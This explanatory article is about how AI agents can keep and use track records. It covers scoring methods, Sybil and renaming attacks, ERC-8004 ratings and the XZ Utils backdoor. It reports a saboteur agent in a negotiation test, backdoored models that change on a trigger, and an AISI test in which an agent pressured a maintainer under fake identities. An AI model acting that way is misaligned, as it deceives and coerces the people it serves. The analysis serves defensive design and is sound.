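| 2 | 1, right | 0.5, right | 0.5, wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | right |
| 3 | 1, right | 0.5, wrong | 0.25, wrong | 1 | 0.75 | right |
| 4 | 1, wrong | 0.25, right | 0.125, right | 0.375 | 1 | wrong |
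| 5 | 0.5, right | 0.25, wrong | 0.125, wrong | 0.5 | 0.375 | right |
| After | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | | | |

In round 1 the office agent has no information about its sources, so it follows the majority and makes a mistake. By round 3 the colleague's agent has more weight than the other two sources combined, and the office agent gets the right answer against the majority. The drawback appears in round 4, when the best source is wrong and the office agent follows it. Over the five rounds the office agent makes two mistakes, compared with three for a simple majority vote and one for the best source.

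The guarantee comes from following the total weight. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. With $n$ sources the total starts at $n$, so after $M$ mistakes by the agent it is at most $n(3/4)^M$. Meanwhile, a source that has made $m$ mistakes has a weight of exactly $(1/2)^m$, and no single weight can exceed the total. For the best source, therefore,

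$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m\le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M\le\frac{m+\log_2 n}{\log_2(4/3)}\approx 2.41\,(m+\log_2 n)$$

In the example $m$ is 1 and $n$ is 3, so the agent could have made at most six mistakes. Extra sources, even bad ones, raise this limit only slightly. With 1,000 sources, the best of which makes 10 mistakes, the agent makes at most 48, and doubling the number of sources adds two or three to that limit.

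The proof does not depend on who the sources are or whether they are honest, so it holds even if they copy each other or conspire. A dishonest source can mislead the agent only by being wrong, and each time it is wrong it loses half its weight. This is the strongest theoretical support for basing a source's standing on outcomes. However, the agent must learn the true outcome after each question to know which weights to halve. If it learns the outcomes of only some questions, the guarantee covers only those. The agent must also recognize each source from one round to the next.

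However, the guarantee is relative to the best source, so it is weak when every source is poor. If the best of three sources is wrong on 40 questions out of 100, the formula allows the agent 100 mistakes, so it guarantees nothing. A gentler version, which cuts the weight of a wrong source by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, gives a better bound here. Instead of following the heavier side, the agent follows one source picked at random, with chances proportional to the weights. The expected number of mistakes is then at most $(1+\varepsilon)m+(\ln n)/\varepsilon$, provided that nobody can set the questions and answers knowing in advance which source the agent will pick. In the same example, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, this comes to about 55.

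The weights are also not probabilities. If each error halves a source's weight, then after 100 questions a source with 10 errors has about a billion times the weight of one with 40, though the weaker source is right more often than not. If the better source then becomes unreliable, it must make 30 more errors than the other before their weights are equal. So multiplicative weights, like beta scores, need some form of forgetting when sources change. One remedy is a minimum weight, which lets a source with a low weight recover quickly.

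### MiniRep and the older scores

MiniRep applies reputation to groups of language models that answer the same question. In the main tests, ten agents each gave an answer, up to three of them could be hostile, and the system chose seven answers to combine. Zhang and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of the three subjects. They varied the mix of models, the choice of hostile agents and the kind of attack, for 112 attack conditions per subject.

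The system keeps a slow and a fast record of the quality of each agent's answers. The slow one resembles a beta score with more imaginary evidence. It starts at 0.30, weighted as if it were the average of 12 earlier answers, so one perfect answer raises it only to 0.35. The fast one is a moving average that moves 30% of the way towards a new result when that result is below the current average, and 8% when it is above. An agent at 0.80 on the fast record drops to 0.62 after an answer rated 0.20, then needs nine answers rated 0.80 to recover half of the loss.

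This catches a sudden decline quickly, but it means the average does not estimate accuracy. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, the average for an agent that was right 90% of the time would hover around 0.71. MiniRep sensibly compares the fast record with the slow one to detect a decline. Putting 0.71 into Bayes' rule as the agent's chance of being right would be a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with several other methods, including equal votes, beta reputation and EigenTrust. EigenTrust was designed for file-sharing networks in which participants rate each other, and it gives more influence to ratings from participants whom others trust. The agents in these tests did not rate each other, so the researchers treated every agent as having given the same set of ratings. Giving trusted agents' ratings more influence therefore had no effect, and EigenTrust gave each agent a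 share based on its good evidence minus its bad evidence, with a floor at zero.

Past records helped a great deal on the emotion task, where an answer counts as correct only if it has exactly the right set of labels. Attacks reduced the accuracy of equal votes from 18.5% to 10.7%, while beta reputation fell only from 21.5% to 19.6% and MiniRep from 21.8% to 21.2%. EigenTrust fell from 17.8% to 12.4%, close to the result for equal votes. This is probably because most agents had more bad evidence than good on such a hard task, so their shares fell to the minimum and the system treated them alike.

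MiniRep had its largest lead in mathematics, where it scored 62.0% under attack and beta reputation, the next best method, scored 54.4%. The attacks lowered MiniRep's score by almost five points and beta reputation's by less than one, so the lead came from MiniRep's much higher score without attacks, 66.8% against about 55%. Equal votes scored 59.3% without attacks, so weighting agents by their beta scores was worse here than ignoring their records. In programming, MiniRep led EigenTrust by only 0.2 points under attack and trailed equal votes by 1.8 points without attacks.

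These results do not show that MiniRep keeps better records than the older methods, because it differs from them in two other ways. It examines the current answers before combining them, while the older methods use only past records. It also increases an agent's weight more sharply as the agent's record improves. The beta method gives an agent with a score of 0.9 less than twice the vote of an agent with 0.5. In MiniRep, the same difference in the long-term record of correctness multiplies the starting weight by about 29. On the emotion task, MiniRep also uses a different rule to combine the sets of labels.

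The comparison has a more basic weakness as evidence about track records, because the quality estimates behind all the records came from a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) trained to recognise correct answers. The researchers used the true outcomes only to calculate the final scores. If the small model regularly overrates some kind of wrong answer, every method will reward the agents that give it. The guarantee for multiplicative weights would not apply here either, since it requires true outcomes. The comparison also reports averages without tests of statistical significance, so the small differences may be due to chance.

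### When the model counts and code computes

A language model can misjudge evidence and also get the arithmetic wrong, so it makes sense to separate the two jobs. The preprint *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of repeated negotiation. Five agents, acting for organisations such as a transport department and a privacy group, negotiate over projects with five issues and four options for each. A deal needs four of the five votes. One agent has the secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but it must give plausible reasons for its votes. The same agents play 20 games, and each updates its trust in the others after every game.

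The researchers tried three ways of updating the trust score. In one, the model fills in a fixed rubric and works out the new score itself. In another, it chooses its own criteria and again works out the score. In the third, an adaptation of beta reputation, the model only counts events in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score.

A positive event might be a party accepting an offer that meets its own stated conditions, or keeping a promise. A negative event might be a party demanding an option, rejecting it when offered, and then demanding it again. A refusal alone does not count as negative. The code converts the counts from each game into shares that add up to 1, so a game with many events weighs no more than a game with few. It then multiplies the old evidence by 0.9, adds the new shares and applies the beta formula.

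Suppose an agent counts three positive events and one negative event for another party in the first game. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and the trust score is 1.75/3, or 0.58. In the next game it counts a single negative event. The old shares fade to 0.675 and 0.225, the new event adds 1 to the negative total, and the score falls to 1.675/3.9, or 0.43. Anyone with the transcript can check the counts and recompute the score from them.

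Sarker and colleagues say that an honest agent has detected the saboteur when it trusts the saboteur less than every other party. In the main setting, which had two stubborn negotiators and two flexible ones, the success of each method depended on the model:

| Method | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Grok-4.1-Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Model counts, code computes | 89.5–95.4% across both models | 89.5–95.4% across both models |
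| Fixed rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Model's own criteria | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

The division of labour never gave the best result, but it was the only method that did not do badly with any of the models. That makes it a good default when nobody knows which method suits a model.

With beta reputation, trust in honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the agents recorded few negative events for it. After 20 games, the saboteur had about the same score as a stranger. The code stores the amount of evidence behind each score but does not pass it to the negotiating model, so a long mixed record and no record can look the same in the model's input.

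Good estimates alone also did not produce more deals. When agents saw the trust scores without advice on how to use them, no method significantly raised the agreement rate compared with having no scores, even though every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur.

The researchers then added instructions on how to use trust when proposing and voting. In the setting with one stubborn negotiator, Grok agents with beta scores reached agreement 68.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for agents without trust scores. The same instructions helped much less when the scores carried no real information. Agreement was 49.0% with every score fixed at 0.5 and 55.5% with random scores.

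Sarker and colleagues used a replay to test whether the instructions improved the scores or how agents used them. Without the instructions, Grok's agents reached agreement in only 35.5% of games. When the researchers gave the beta scores formed by those agents to agents that had the instructions, agreement rose to 66.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from how the agents used the scores. Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately but gained less. Its largest increase was 16 points, and none of its changes in the main setting was significant.

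In the failed games, an honest but stubborn negotiator often rejected an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one, and its vote and the saboteur's together blocked the deal. The stubborn agent usually knew whom to distrust, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote was decisive because the saboteur was certain to reject the deal. A developer who adds trust scores to an agent should therefore also tell the agent how to use them, or have code apply them. Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, reached agreement in over 94% of games without trust scores, so they had little room to improve on this benchmark.

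### Records without an answer key

An agent may also ignore a track record it has been given. In another preprint, *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving small models a new question, along with two peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. After training the models in this setting, the researchers reversed the peers' behaviour on the new question only. A model that relied on the record should then follow the wrong peer, and its accuracy should collapse.

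When the peers gave their reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. The models had learned to judge the answers in front of them and made little use of the past. But they still depended on their peers. When both peers answered the new question wrongly, Qwen's accuracy on mathematics fell to 48.7% if the peers gave their reasoning and 5.4% if they didn't.

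Zhou and colleagues responded by splitting the task into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the peers' past answers and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it sees the summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the past answers. Since the model writes the summary before it sees the new answers, a persuasive new answer cannot affect the summary. In one version, the model must also name the most reliable peer, and during training it gets a reward for naming the right one.

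Separating training into two stages matters more than the reward. Adding the same reward to single-stage training lowered Qwen's accuracy in mathematics from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model used clues in the new answers to guess which peer was reliable. With two stages and the reward, accuracy reached 81.1%. These figures are for peers that gave answers without reasoning.

They then tested larger models with four peers on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of knowledge questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In the natural setting, the peers were one strong model and three weak ones. In the adversarial setting, one peer always argued for the correct answer and three argued for wrong ones. The table shows accuracy when peers gave no reasoning, first without the history and then with the two-stage method. Only Qwen 3-4B received extra training.

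| Model | MMLU-Pro, natural | MMLU-Pro, adversarial | GPQA, natural | GPQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 67.8 → 71.1% | 70.0 → 82.2% | 42.5 → 70.0% | 47.5 → 67.5% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 73.3 → 77.8% | 75.6 → 83.3% | 65.0 → 75.0% | 70.0 → 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 → 86.7% | 85.6 → 88.9% | 90.0 → 95.0% | 92.5 → 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8 → 85.6% | 91.1 → 96.7% | 90.0 → 85.0% | 90.0 → 100.0% |

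The method helped most when peers were deceptive or the model was weak. The test sets were small, with 90 questions from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA, so each GPQA question is worth 2.5 percentage points. Frontier models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time, and the smaller Qwen models gradually learned to do so through training. With the two-stage method, reversing the peers' behaviour did cause performance to collapse, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. This confirms that the model was using the record and shows how much a formerly reliable peer can harm a model that relies on it.

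In both the formal definition and the appendix's sample, the history in these tests lists past questions and the peers' answers but not the correct answers, so it is not a track record in the full sense. In one sample entry, four peers answer a question about the first day of spring in the United States. Jack chooses 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March, and nothing marks George as right. Under the first-stage instructions, the model must work out whether each peer answered each past question correctly. The researchers used the true identity of the reliable peer to reward the model in training, but the model is not given that identity when it reads a new history.

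The model is therefore marking its peers against its own knowledge. That works for the first day of spring, which most models know. It works less well on subjects where the model is weak, and those are the subjects on which it most needs advice. Suppose the past questions have yes-or-no answers, a peer is right with probability $a$, the model marks with accuracy $c$, and their errors are independent. The model will then mark the peer as right with probability

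$$ac+(1-a)(1-c)=(1-c)+(2c-1)\,a$$

On two-option questions, a model whose own accuracy is 60% will approve 58% of the answers of a peer that is right 90% of the time, and 52% of the answers of a peer that is right 60% of the time. The real difference of 30 points shrinks to 6, too few to detect from five past questions. If the model's own accuracy is 50%, the difference disappears, and below 50% the model prefers the worse peer. The problem is milder when questions have ten options, as many in MMLU-Pro do, because two independent errors rarely coincide. It was milder still in these tests because the reliable peer was so much better than the others.

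Shared errors are harder to deal with. When a model marks a peer against its own answers, the peer gets full marks for mistakes they share and loses marks for being right where the model is wrong. More history does not correct this, since the model marks every new entry the same way. The office agent would have this problem if it marked the colleague's past messages against its own notes.

When the outcomes are known, a simple fix is to have software write the correct answer beside each past answer before the model reads the history, as Feng and colleagues do when they update their advisers' scores from verified outcomes. Code can then count the right and wrong answers for each subject and give the model both counts, so the model doesn't have to grade anything itself.

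## How a good record can mislead, and why records still need identity

The colleague's agent has two years of checked reports behind it. Those reports support this morning's message about Ruiz only if the party that earned the record also sent the message and still behaves as it did then. Every track record depends on these two conditions, and the log can't confirm them because it lists only past claims. If the IT department replaced the model behind the agent last night, the name, signing key and old entries would look the same as yesterday.

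That failure would be an accident, but people can also make the premise fail on purpose.

### One party with many names

Suppose one person opens three accounts and uses each to report a departure that the whole office already knows about. Each account now has one success, and three such sources together outweigh the colleague's agent. If all three then claim that Ruiz is still on the project, the office agent will treat them as independent and accept the claim. If it had identified the accounts as belonging to one person, it would count them as one source, and the colleague's agent would outweigh them.

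This is a Sybil attack. Many large peer-to-peer networks guard against faulty members by relying on several members instead of one, but that protection fails if one party controls many of the identities. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under assumptions he considers extreme and unrealistic, such as all participants having equal resources. A company's IT department is such an authority because it issues the accounts, but an open network usually has none.

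A group of agents can also provide fewer independent sources than it seems to, even when no one cheats. If ten companies each run an agent on the same model, all ten agents may repeat that model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' MiniRep system therefore limits the influence of groups of agents that share an underlying model.

### Dropping a bad name

A source with one right claim and nine wrong ones has a beta score of 2/12, or 0.17. If it opens a new account, it starts again at 0.5. Where sources can easily open new accounts, any source that scores below a newcomer can raise its score this way.

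This also breaks the guarantee for multiplicative weights, which relies on wrong sources losing weight permanently. Suppose one source is always right and two others are always wrong. If the two can return under new names after each error, each starts again with a weight of 1. They then outvote the good source 2 to 1 on every question, and the office agent is wrong every time.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to analyse this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They found that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established reputations. In their model, no other arrangement sustains much more cooperation.

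Making new sources earn trust slowly is meant to deter cheats who return under new names, but it also burdens honest newcomers. Suppose the office agent acts only on sources that score at least 0.8. Under the usual beta score, a new source reaches 0.8 after three right answers. If the agent instead starts each source with one imaginary right claim and four wrong ones, a score of 0.2, a new source needs 15 right answers. A cheat has to give 15 right answers again after every return, but an honest newcomer also has to give 12 more than before because of what other people did under names they have since dropped.

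Newcomers would be trusted less even if nobody set out to deter cheats. If nine in ten new names belong to honest sources that are right 90% of the time, and the rest belong to cheats that are right 10% of the time, a new name should score 0.82. If easy renaming raises the share of cheats to half, the score should fall to 0.5.

### Cheap answers and one expensive lie

A source can also earn a high score by answering questions that anyone could answer. Suppose one source gets 80 easy questions and 10 of 20 hard ones right, and scores 91/102, or 0.89. A second source answers only the 20 hard questions, gets 14 right and scores 15/22, or 0.68. The office agent should prefer the second source for the next hard question, because the first scores only 0.5 on hard questions alone.

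The remedy is to record how difficult each question was. If good and bad sources are equally likely to get a question right, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule and should not change the estimate of a source's reliability. *AgentReputation* (2026), a preprint on agents that write, review and audit software, also proposes making an agent's reputation depend on context.

The stakes can also differ between old and new questions. A new source needs eight right answers and no wrong ones to reach a beta score of (8+1)/(8+2), or 0.9. If each answer costs the source \$2, the score costs \$16. Suppose the next question is about a payment, and a lie would earn the source \$500. The source can lie, abandon its name and buy another score of 0.9 for \$16 plus the price of a new name.

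A stricter threshold helps less than one might expect. Reaching a score of $s$ without errors takes $(2s-1)/(1-s)$ right answers. A score of 0.99 therefore takes 98 right answers, which cost \$196, still less than the lie earns.

An honest record also brings future income, which the source loses when it loses its name. But if it can rebuild the record, its loss is at most the cost of rebuilding plus the income it misses meanwhile. Call this total $L$. If a lie lets the source take a share $\theta$ of the value $x$ at stake, lying pays when $\theta x$ is more than $L$. The agent should therefore rely on the record alone only when

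$$x\le\frac{L}{\theta}$$

Suppose the eight answers cost \$16, a new name costs \$1 and the source misses \$3 of income while rebuilding, so $L$ is \$20. If the source could take half of the value at stake, the limit is \$40. Above that limit, the agent needs another safeguard, such as a second independent source, a human check or a deposit that the source would lose.

A score of 0.9 implies a 10% chance of error at any stakes. That may be a fair estimate for honest mistakes, but not for a source that lies only when the stakes are high enough for it to gain from lying. The chance that such a source lies is close to zero below that level and close to one above it. A record of small claims, however long, contains no cases from above that level, so the agent should cap a source's standing according to the stakes.

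The cap has to apply to the total a source could take before the first outcome comes in. If discovering a lie takes a week, ten \$40 claims in that week put \$400 at risk. A source gains nothing by splitting into many names, as long as each name's limit reflects what that name would cost to replace.

Stakes depend on whether a mistake can be undone, as well as on money. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter limits than reversible ones, such as drafting an email. In the office, suspending Ruiz's access by mistake is easy to fix, but nobody can take back payroll data that Ruiz has copied.

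A better reputation can even make betrayal more tempting. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, a preprint, model a market in which reputation brings an agent more business. That raises its honest income, but also the amount it could steal. Let $v$ be the money passing through the agent in one period, $f$ its fee as a share of that money, $\theta$ the share it could steal and $\kappa$ the cost of starting again. Stealing certainly brings in more than that period's honest work if

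$$(\theta-f)\,v>\kappa$$

With a fee of 5%, a stealable share of 80% and a restart cost of \$100, an agent that handles more than about \$133 gains more in a single period by stealing than by staying honest. The full model also counts the future income the agent would lose, which can be enough to keep it honest.

Gatta and colleagues also examine deposits. Suppose the agent in this example handles \$1,000 per period, and each dollar it ties up costs it two cents per period. It would have to deposit about \$663 to make stealing no more profitable than one period of honest work. That deposit would cost an honest agent about \$13 per period, more than a quarter of its \$50 in fees. They note that a larger deposit can also change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. These results come from a theoretical model, so the real costs would have to be measured in each market.

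### Two attacks on software maintainers

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that most versions of Linux include. From late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan sent the project useful improvements. Over the next two years it earned the trust of the maintainer, Lasse Collin, and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024 it published two versions with a hidden backdoor, which on some systems would have let the attacker run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had slowed slightly, traced the cause and reported the backdoor on 29 March 2024. Most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the new releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

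A persistent name did not prevent this attack. As far as anyone knows, the same party earned the record and published the backdoor, and most of its earlier work was genuine. Its behaviour changed once it could do a great deal of damage. The persistent name did help afterwards, because other developers could find and re-examine everything the account had contributed.

A cap based on stakes would have treated a release for millions of computers differently from a small repair. For example, a rule requiring a second person to compare the release files with the public code before each release could have exposed the script that appeared only in the release files.

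In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in August 2026, a maintainer rejected an agent's code, and the agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. This approach works without a good record if the maintainer mistakes several names for several people. The test shows that an agent can behave this way, but not how often agents do so in ordinary use.

The two methods can also be combined. In 2022, accounts with little other history complained on the XZ mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to add another maintainer. Many observers suspect the attacker controlled them. Capping a trusted contributor's power does not prevent this pressure. The maintainer needs either to know how many independent people are complaining or to ignore the number of complaints and judge the code.

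### Can a language-model agent have a track record?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability, argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reputation works as a loop in which a community observes a party, rewards or punishes it, and so changes what it does next.
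2. An agent is an assembly of parts, including a model, a prompt, tools and a memory store, and its operator can replace any of them without changing its name.
3. Replacing a part can change how the agent behaves, so its old ratings may describe a different agent.
4. Punishment does not reform the agent, because its model stays fixed during use and its operator can erase its memory.
5. Anyone can copy an agent or start a new one at almost no cost, so it is easy to escape a bad reputation.
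6. Reputation therefore neither predicts nor disciplines what such an agent does.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions for the loop. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, meet others repeatedly and suffer when its reputation falls. It and the community must both remember what happened. Others must be able to observe its behaviour and learn from its punishment, and a new identity must be hard to get. They trace all eight to the human body, which persists, feels pain and cannot be copied.

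The conditions are plausible if reputation is meant to discipline an agent, but predicting its behaviour requires fewer of them. A thermometer has a track record although it neither remembers its errors nor suffers from them. To use that record, someone only has to know that it is the same thermometer, compare its readings with the true temperatures and have reason to think it still works the same way. Hu and colleagues themselves say reputation can guide either trust in a party's commitments or mere reliance on its regular behaviour. They say that agents' reputations cannot support such trust, but can still support reliance in a degraded form. The office agent only needs to rely on the regular behaviour of the colleague's agent.

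An operator can swap the parts of an agent without changing its name. Hu and colleagues add that one name can hide a team of agents running on different models. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a preprint, points out that older reputation methods such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with replaced code or with behaviour that varies between topics.

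It is less clear how much a swap matters. Hu and colleagues cite research in which telling a model to play a particular character increased the toxicity of its output up to sixfold. They cite another study in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. These effects are large, but they do not show how much a new prompt would change an agent's accuracy about who has left a project, which has to be measured separately for each kind of question.

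A punishment can work even if only the agent's operator suffers from it. In the model that Gatta and colleagues use, deterrence works through lost income, so it needs only a controller that cares about money. Hu and colleagues reply that this solution is becoming less reliable. Today's commercial services have identifiable operators, but in a long chain of delegation the blame may fall on a person who had little control, and some agents may have no responsible owner. Their objection is strong for agents without a responsible owner, but weak in the office, where everyone knows which colleague runs the scheduling agent.

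Their claim about easily made copies also depends on the setting. They cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation function can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning it treats all identities alike. A system that gives more weight to a few reviewers it already knows is not symmetric, so the proof does not apply to it. Nor does the proof apply to the office agent when it relies on accounts that the IT department has issued.

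The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Hu and colleagues draw. A record attached only to a name is unsafe, because the name doesn't identify what is now running under it. The argument leaves open whether a record could be attached to something better than a name.

### Restarting the record when the agent changes

Hu and colleagues describe one way to do this, although they see it as part of a replacement for reputation. A system can cryptographically bind an agent's identity to its exact configuration of model, prompt, tools and memory, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a preprint, proposes something similar for networks of agents. When a provider changes the model behind an advertised service, the earlier evidence expires and the service has to pass its checks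 again. Evidence also loses value after a set time, even if nothing has visibly changed.

Hu and colleagues leave open the question of how large a change must be to reset an agent's record, which they call the granularity problem. An agent may save new notes after every task. If each note reset its record, its beta score would keep returning to 0.5 and the agent would never earn any standing. If only a new model reset the record, a new prompt could change the agent's behaviour without anyone noticing.

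A full reset is rarely necessary, because the previous version's record is still some evidence about the next one. Suppose an agent has 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones when its operator updates the model. The office agent could keep a tenth of that evidence, which is nine right claims and one wrong one. The table shows how the amount kept affects the score if the new version is wrong five times in a row.

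| Evidence kept | Score after the update | Score after five errors |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| One tenth | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.14 |

If the new version keeps a tenth of the old version's evidence, it starts with a reasonable score but loses it quickly if it turns out to be worse. To choose the fraction, the company could test both versions on old questions with known outcomes and keep more of the evidence if they perform alike.

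Resets also create a loophole. An operator whose agent has a score of 0.17 could change one line of its prompt and get 0.5, just as it could by taking a new name. So a reset should never raise a score by itself. A better version can earn a higher score through new outcomes. The company should keep a record for the operator as well as for each version. If an operator's last four versions all started well and then went wrong, the fifth should start with a low score, even though it has made no mistakes yet.

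An agent can therefore count as the same agent for one purpose and a new one for another. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a preprint, treats identity, memory and executable code as what persists when an agent moves to a new model or server. It distinguishes such a move from restarting or copying the agent, and sets rules to prevent two servers from both acting as the only authorized one. With rules like these, a company can still assign responsibility for the agent's past actions and unfinished work. But the paper says that the model shapes the agent's current behaviour, so the agent's accuracy needs fresh evidence after the move.

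Tying the record to a configuration still leaves two gaps. A provider may update a model without telling anyone, so the office agent also needs a fast-fading record to catch a sudden run of errors. A model's behaviour can also change while its configuration stays fixed. Hu and colleagues cite research on models that behave well during evaluation but change when they meet a particular trigger. The Jia Tan account would have been a problem even if the person behind it had stayed the same, because what the account could gain had changed. The office agent therefore still needs the cap on stakes.

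### ERC-8004 and its public ratings

On an open network, no IT department issues the names or keeps the log. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed to put both on a blockchain, a shared public ledger whose past entries nobody can quietly delete. The draft dates from August 2025, and the system started on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. The fuller text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three registries:

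- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file with the agent's name, description and network addresses. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores clients' ratings. The text specifies a score from 0 to 100, with optional labels and a link to further details, which may include proof of payment.
- The validation registry records independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might run the job again, for example, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent did it correctly.

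The token is a persistent name, but it does not establish that the same party still controls it. Ratings are attached to the agent's number, so anyone who buys the token also gets the seller's reputation. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can also replace the agent's software and keep its reputation. The text warns that the registry cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

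Ratings also record what clients chose to say rather than actual outcomes, and some of those clients may not be real. Under the published text, an agent must sign an authorization before a client can rate it. This keeps out uninvited raters, but a dishonest owner can authorize clients it controls. The text states that Sybil attacks remain possible and relies on other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust.

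In the preprint *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The contracts in use were looser than the published text. They let anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operators rate the agent without having dealt with it, and they accepted almost any number as a rating, even a negative one. The researchers looked for reviewers whose behaviour suggested coordinated fake identities.

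| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents were placeholders that offered no service. On BNB Smart Chain, only 76 reviewers wrote all the ratings. Some reviewers were flagged as suspicious based on patterns in their behaviour, though some of those flagged may be genuine. Without the flagged reviewers, most rated agents on two of the three blockchains would have no usable reputation.

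Faking a reputation was also cheap. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying one at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. A source that had to pay the Base price of \$0.0027 eight times would spend only about two cents. The cap on stakes has to use the cost of the cheapest way to rebuild the record, including fraud, so a record that costs two cents to fake can support almost no reliance, however high its score.

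Even honest ratings were hard to interpret. On Base, 730 ratings above 100 were labelled as revenue, and on Ethereum, some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 while others used 0 to 100 under the same label. The registry's summary function averages whatever ratings the caller selects, so a single extreme value could reduce the score of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

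The validation registry could help most, because it might supply checks that do not depend on clients' opinions. But Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the main networks by May 2026. The evidence so far therefore concerns ratings with weak identity behind them and does not show how a register of independently checked outcomes would perform.

### A lasting name need not be a real one

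Preventing these failures does not require every agent or reviewer to reveal who owns it. Ford and Strauss argue that online services usually fail to hold people accountable because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. A banned user can open another account. They propose "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings where each attendee receives one online persona. Participants do not have to give their legal names, but they cannot collect extra personas or replace one that has a bad reputation.

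A track record needs an identity that its holder cannot easily multiply, replace or pass on. If the log listed the colleague's agent as "Source 7", its two years of reports would be just as informative, provided the company kept that number tied to the same operator and noted each change of configuration. A famous brand name would not make those checked reports any more informative.

A legal name helps when a source's operator could gain more from a lie than the pseudonym is worth. If the company can sue the operator or recover its money, the operator has more to lose, so the office agent can safely rely on the record alone at higher stakes. The name doesn't have to be public. The IT department could keep it sealed and open it only after a serious loss, while the agent continues to judge Source 7 by its outcomes.

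## Why an agent's verdict on its own work is weak evidence

To build a track record, somebody has to find out whether past answers were right. An agent could try to do this itself by rereading its old answers, marking most of them right and storing the marks. Philosophers have studied this procedure for decades, using a car's fuel gauge as their example.

### Checking a gauge by reading it

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she doesn't know that. One day the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she infers that the gauge was right this time. She does the same on the following days with whatever the gauge reads. Eventually she has a long list of correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

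Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that something is wrong with it, because Roxanne never looked inside the tank. After 20 days her list gives the gauge a beta score of 21/22, or 0.95, but a gauge stuck at "full" would have received the same score. Since she would have had a perfect list whether or not the gauge worked, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and the list should not change her opinion of the gauge.

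The faulty step is surprisingly hard to identify. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. It follows that the reading matches the tank's level. Titelbaum shows in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem remains even without the final generalisation from many days to all days. If Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could "prove" with a single glance that it was always right.

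Titelbaum traces the fault to what he calls a no-lose investigation, which meets three conditions:

1. Beforehand, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation will not give her justification for denying it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

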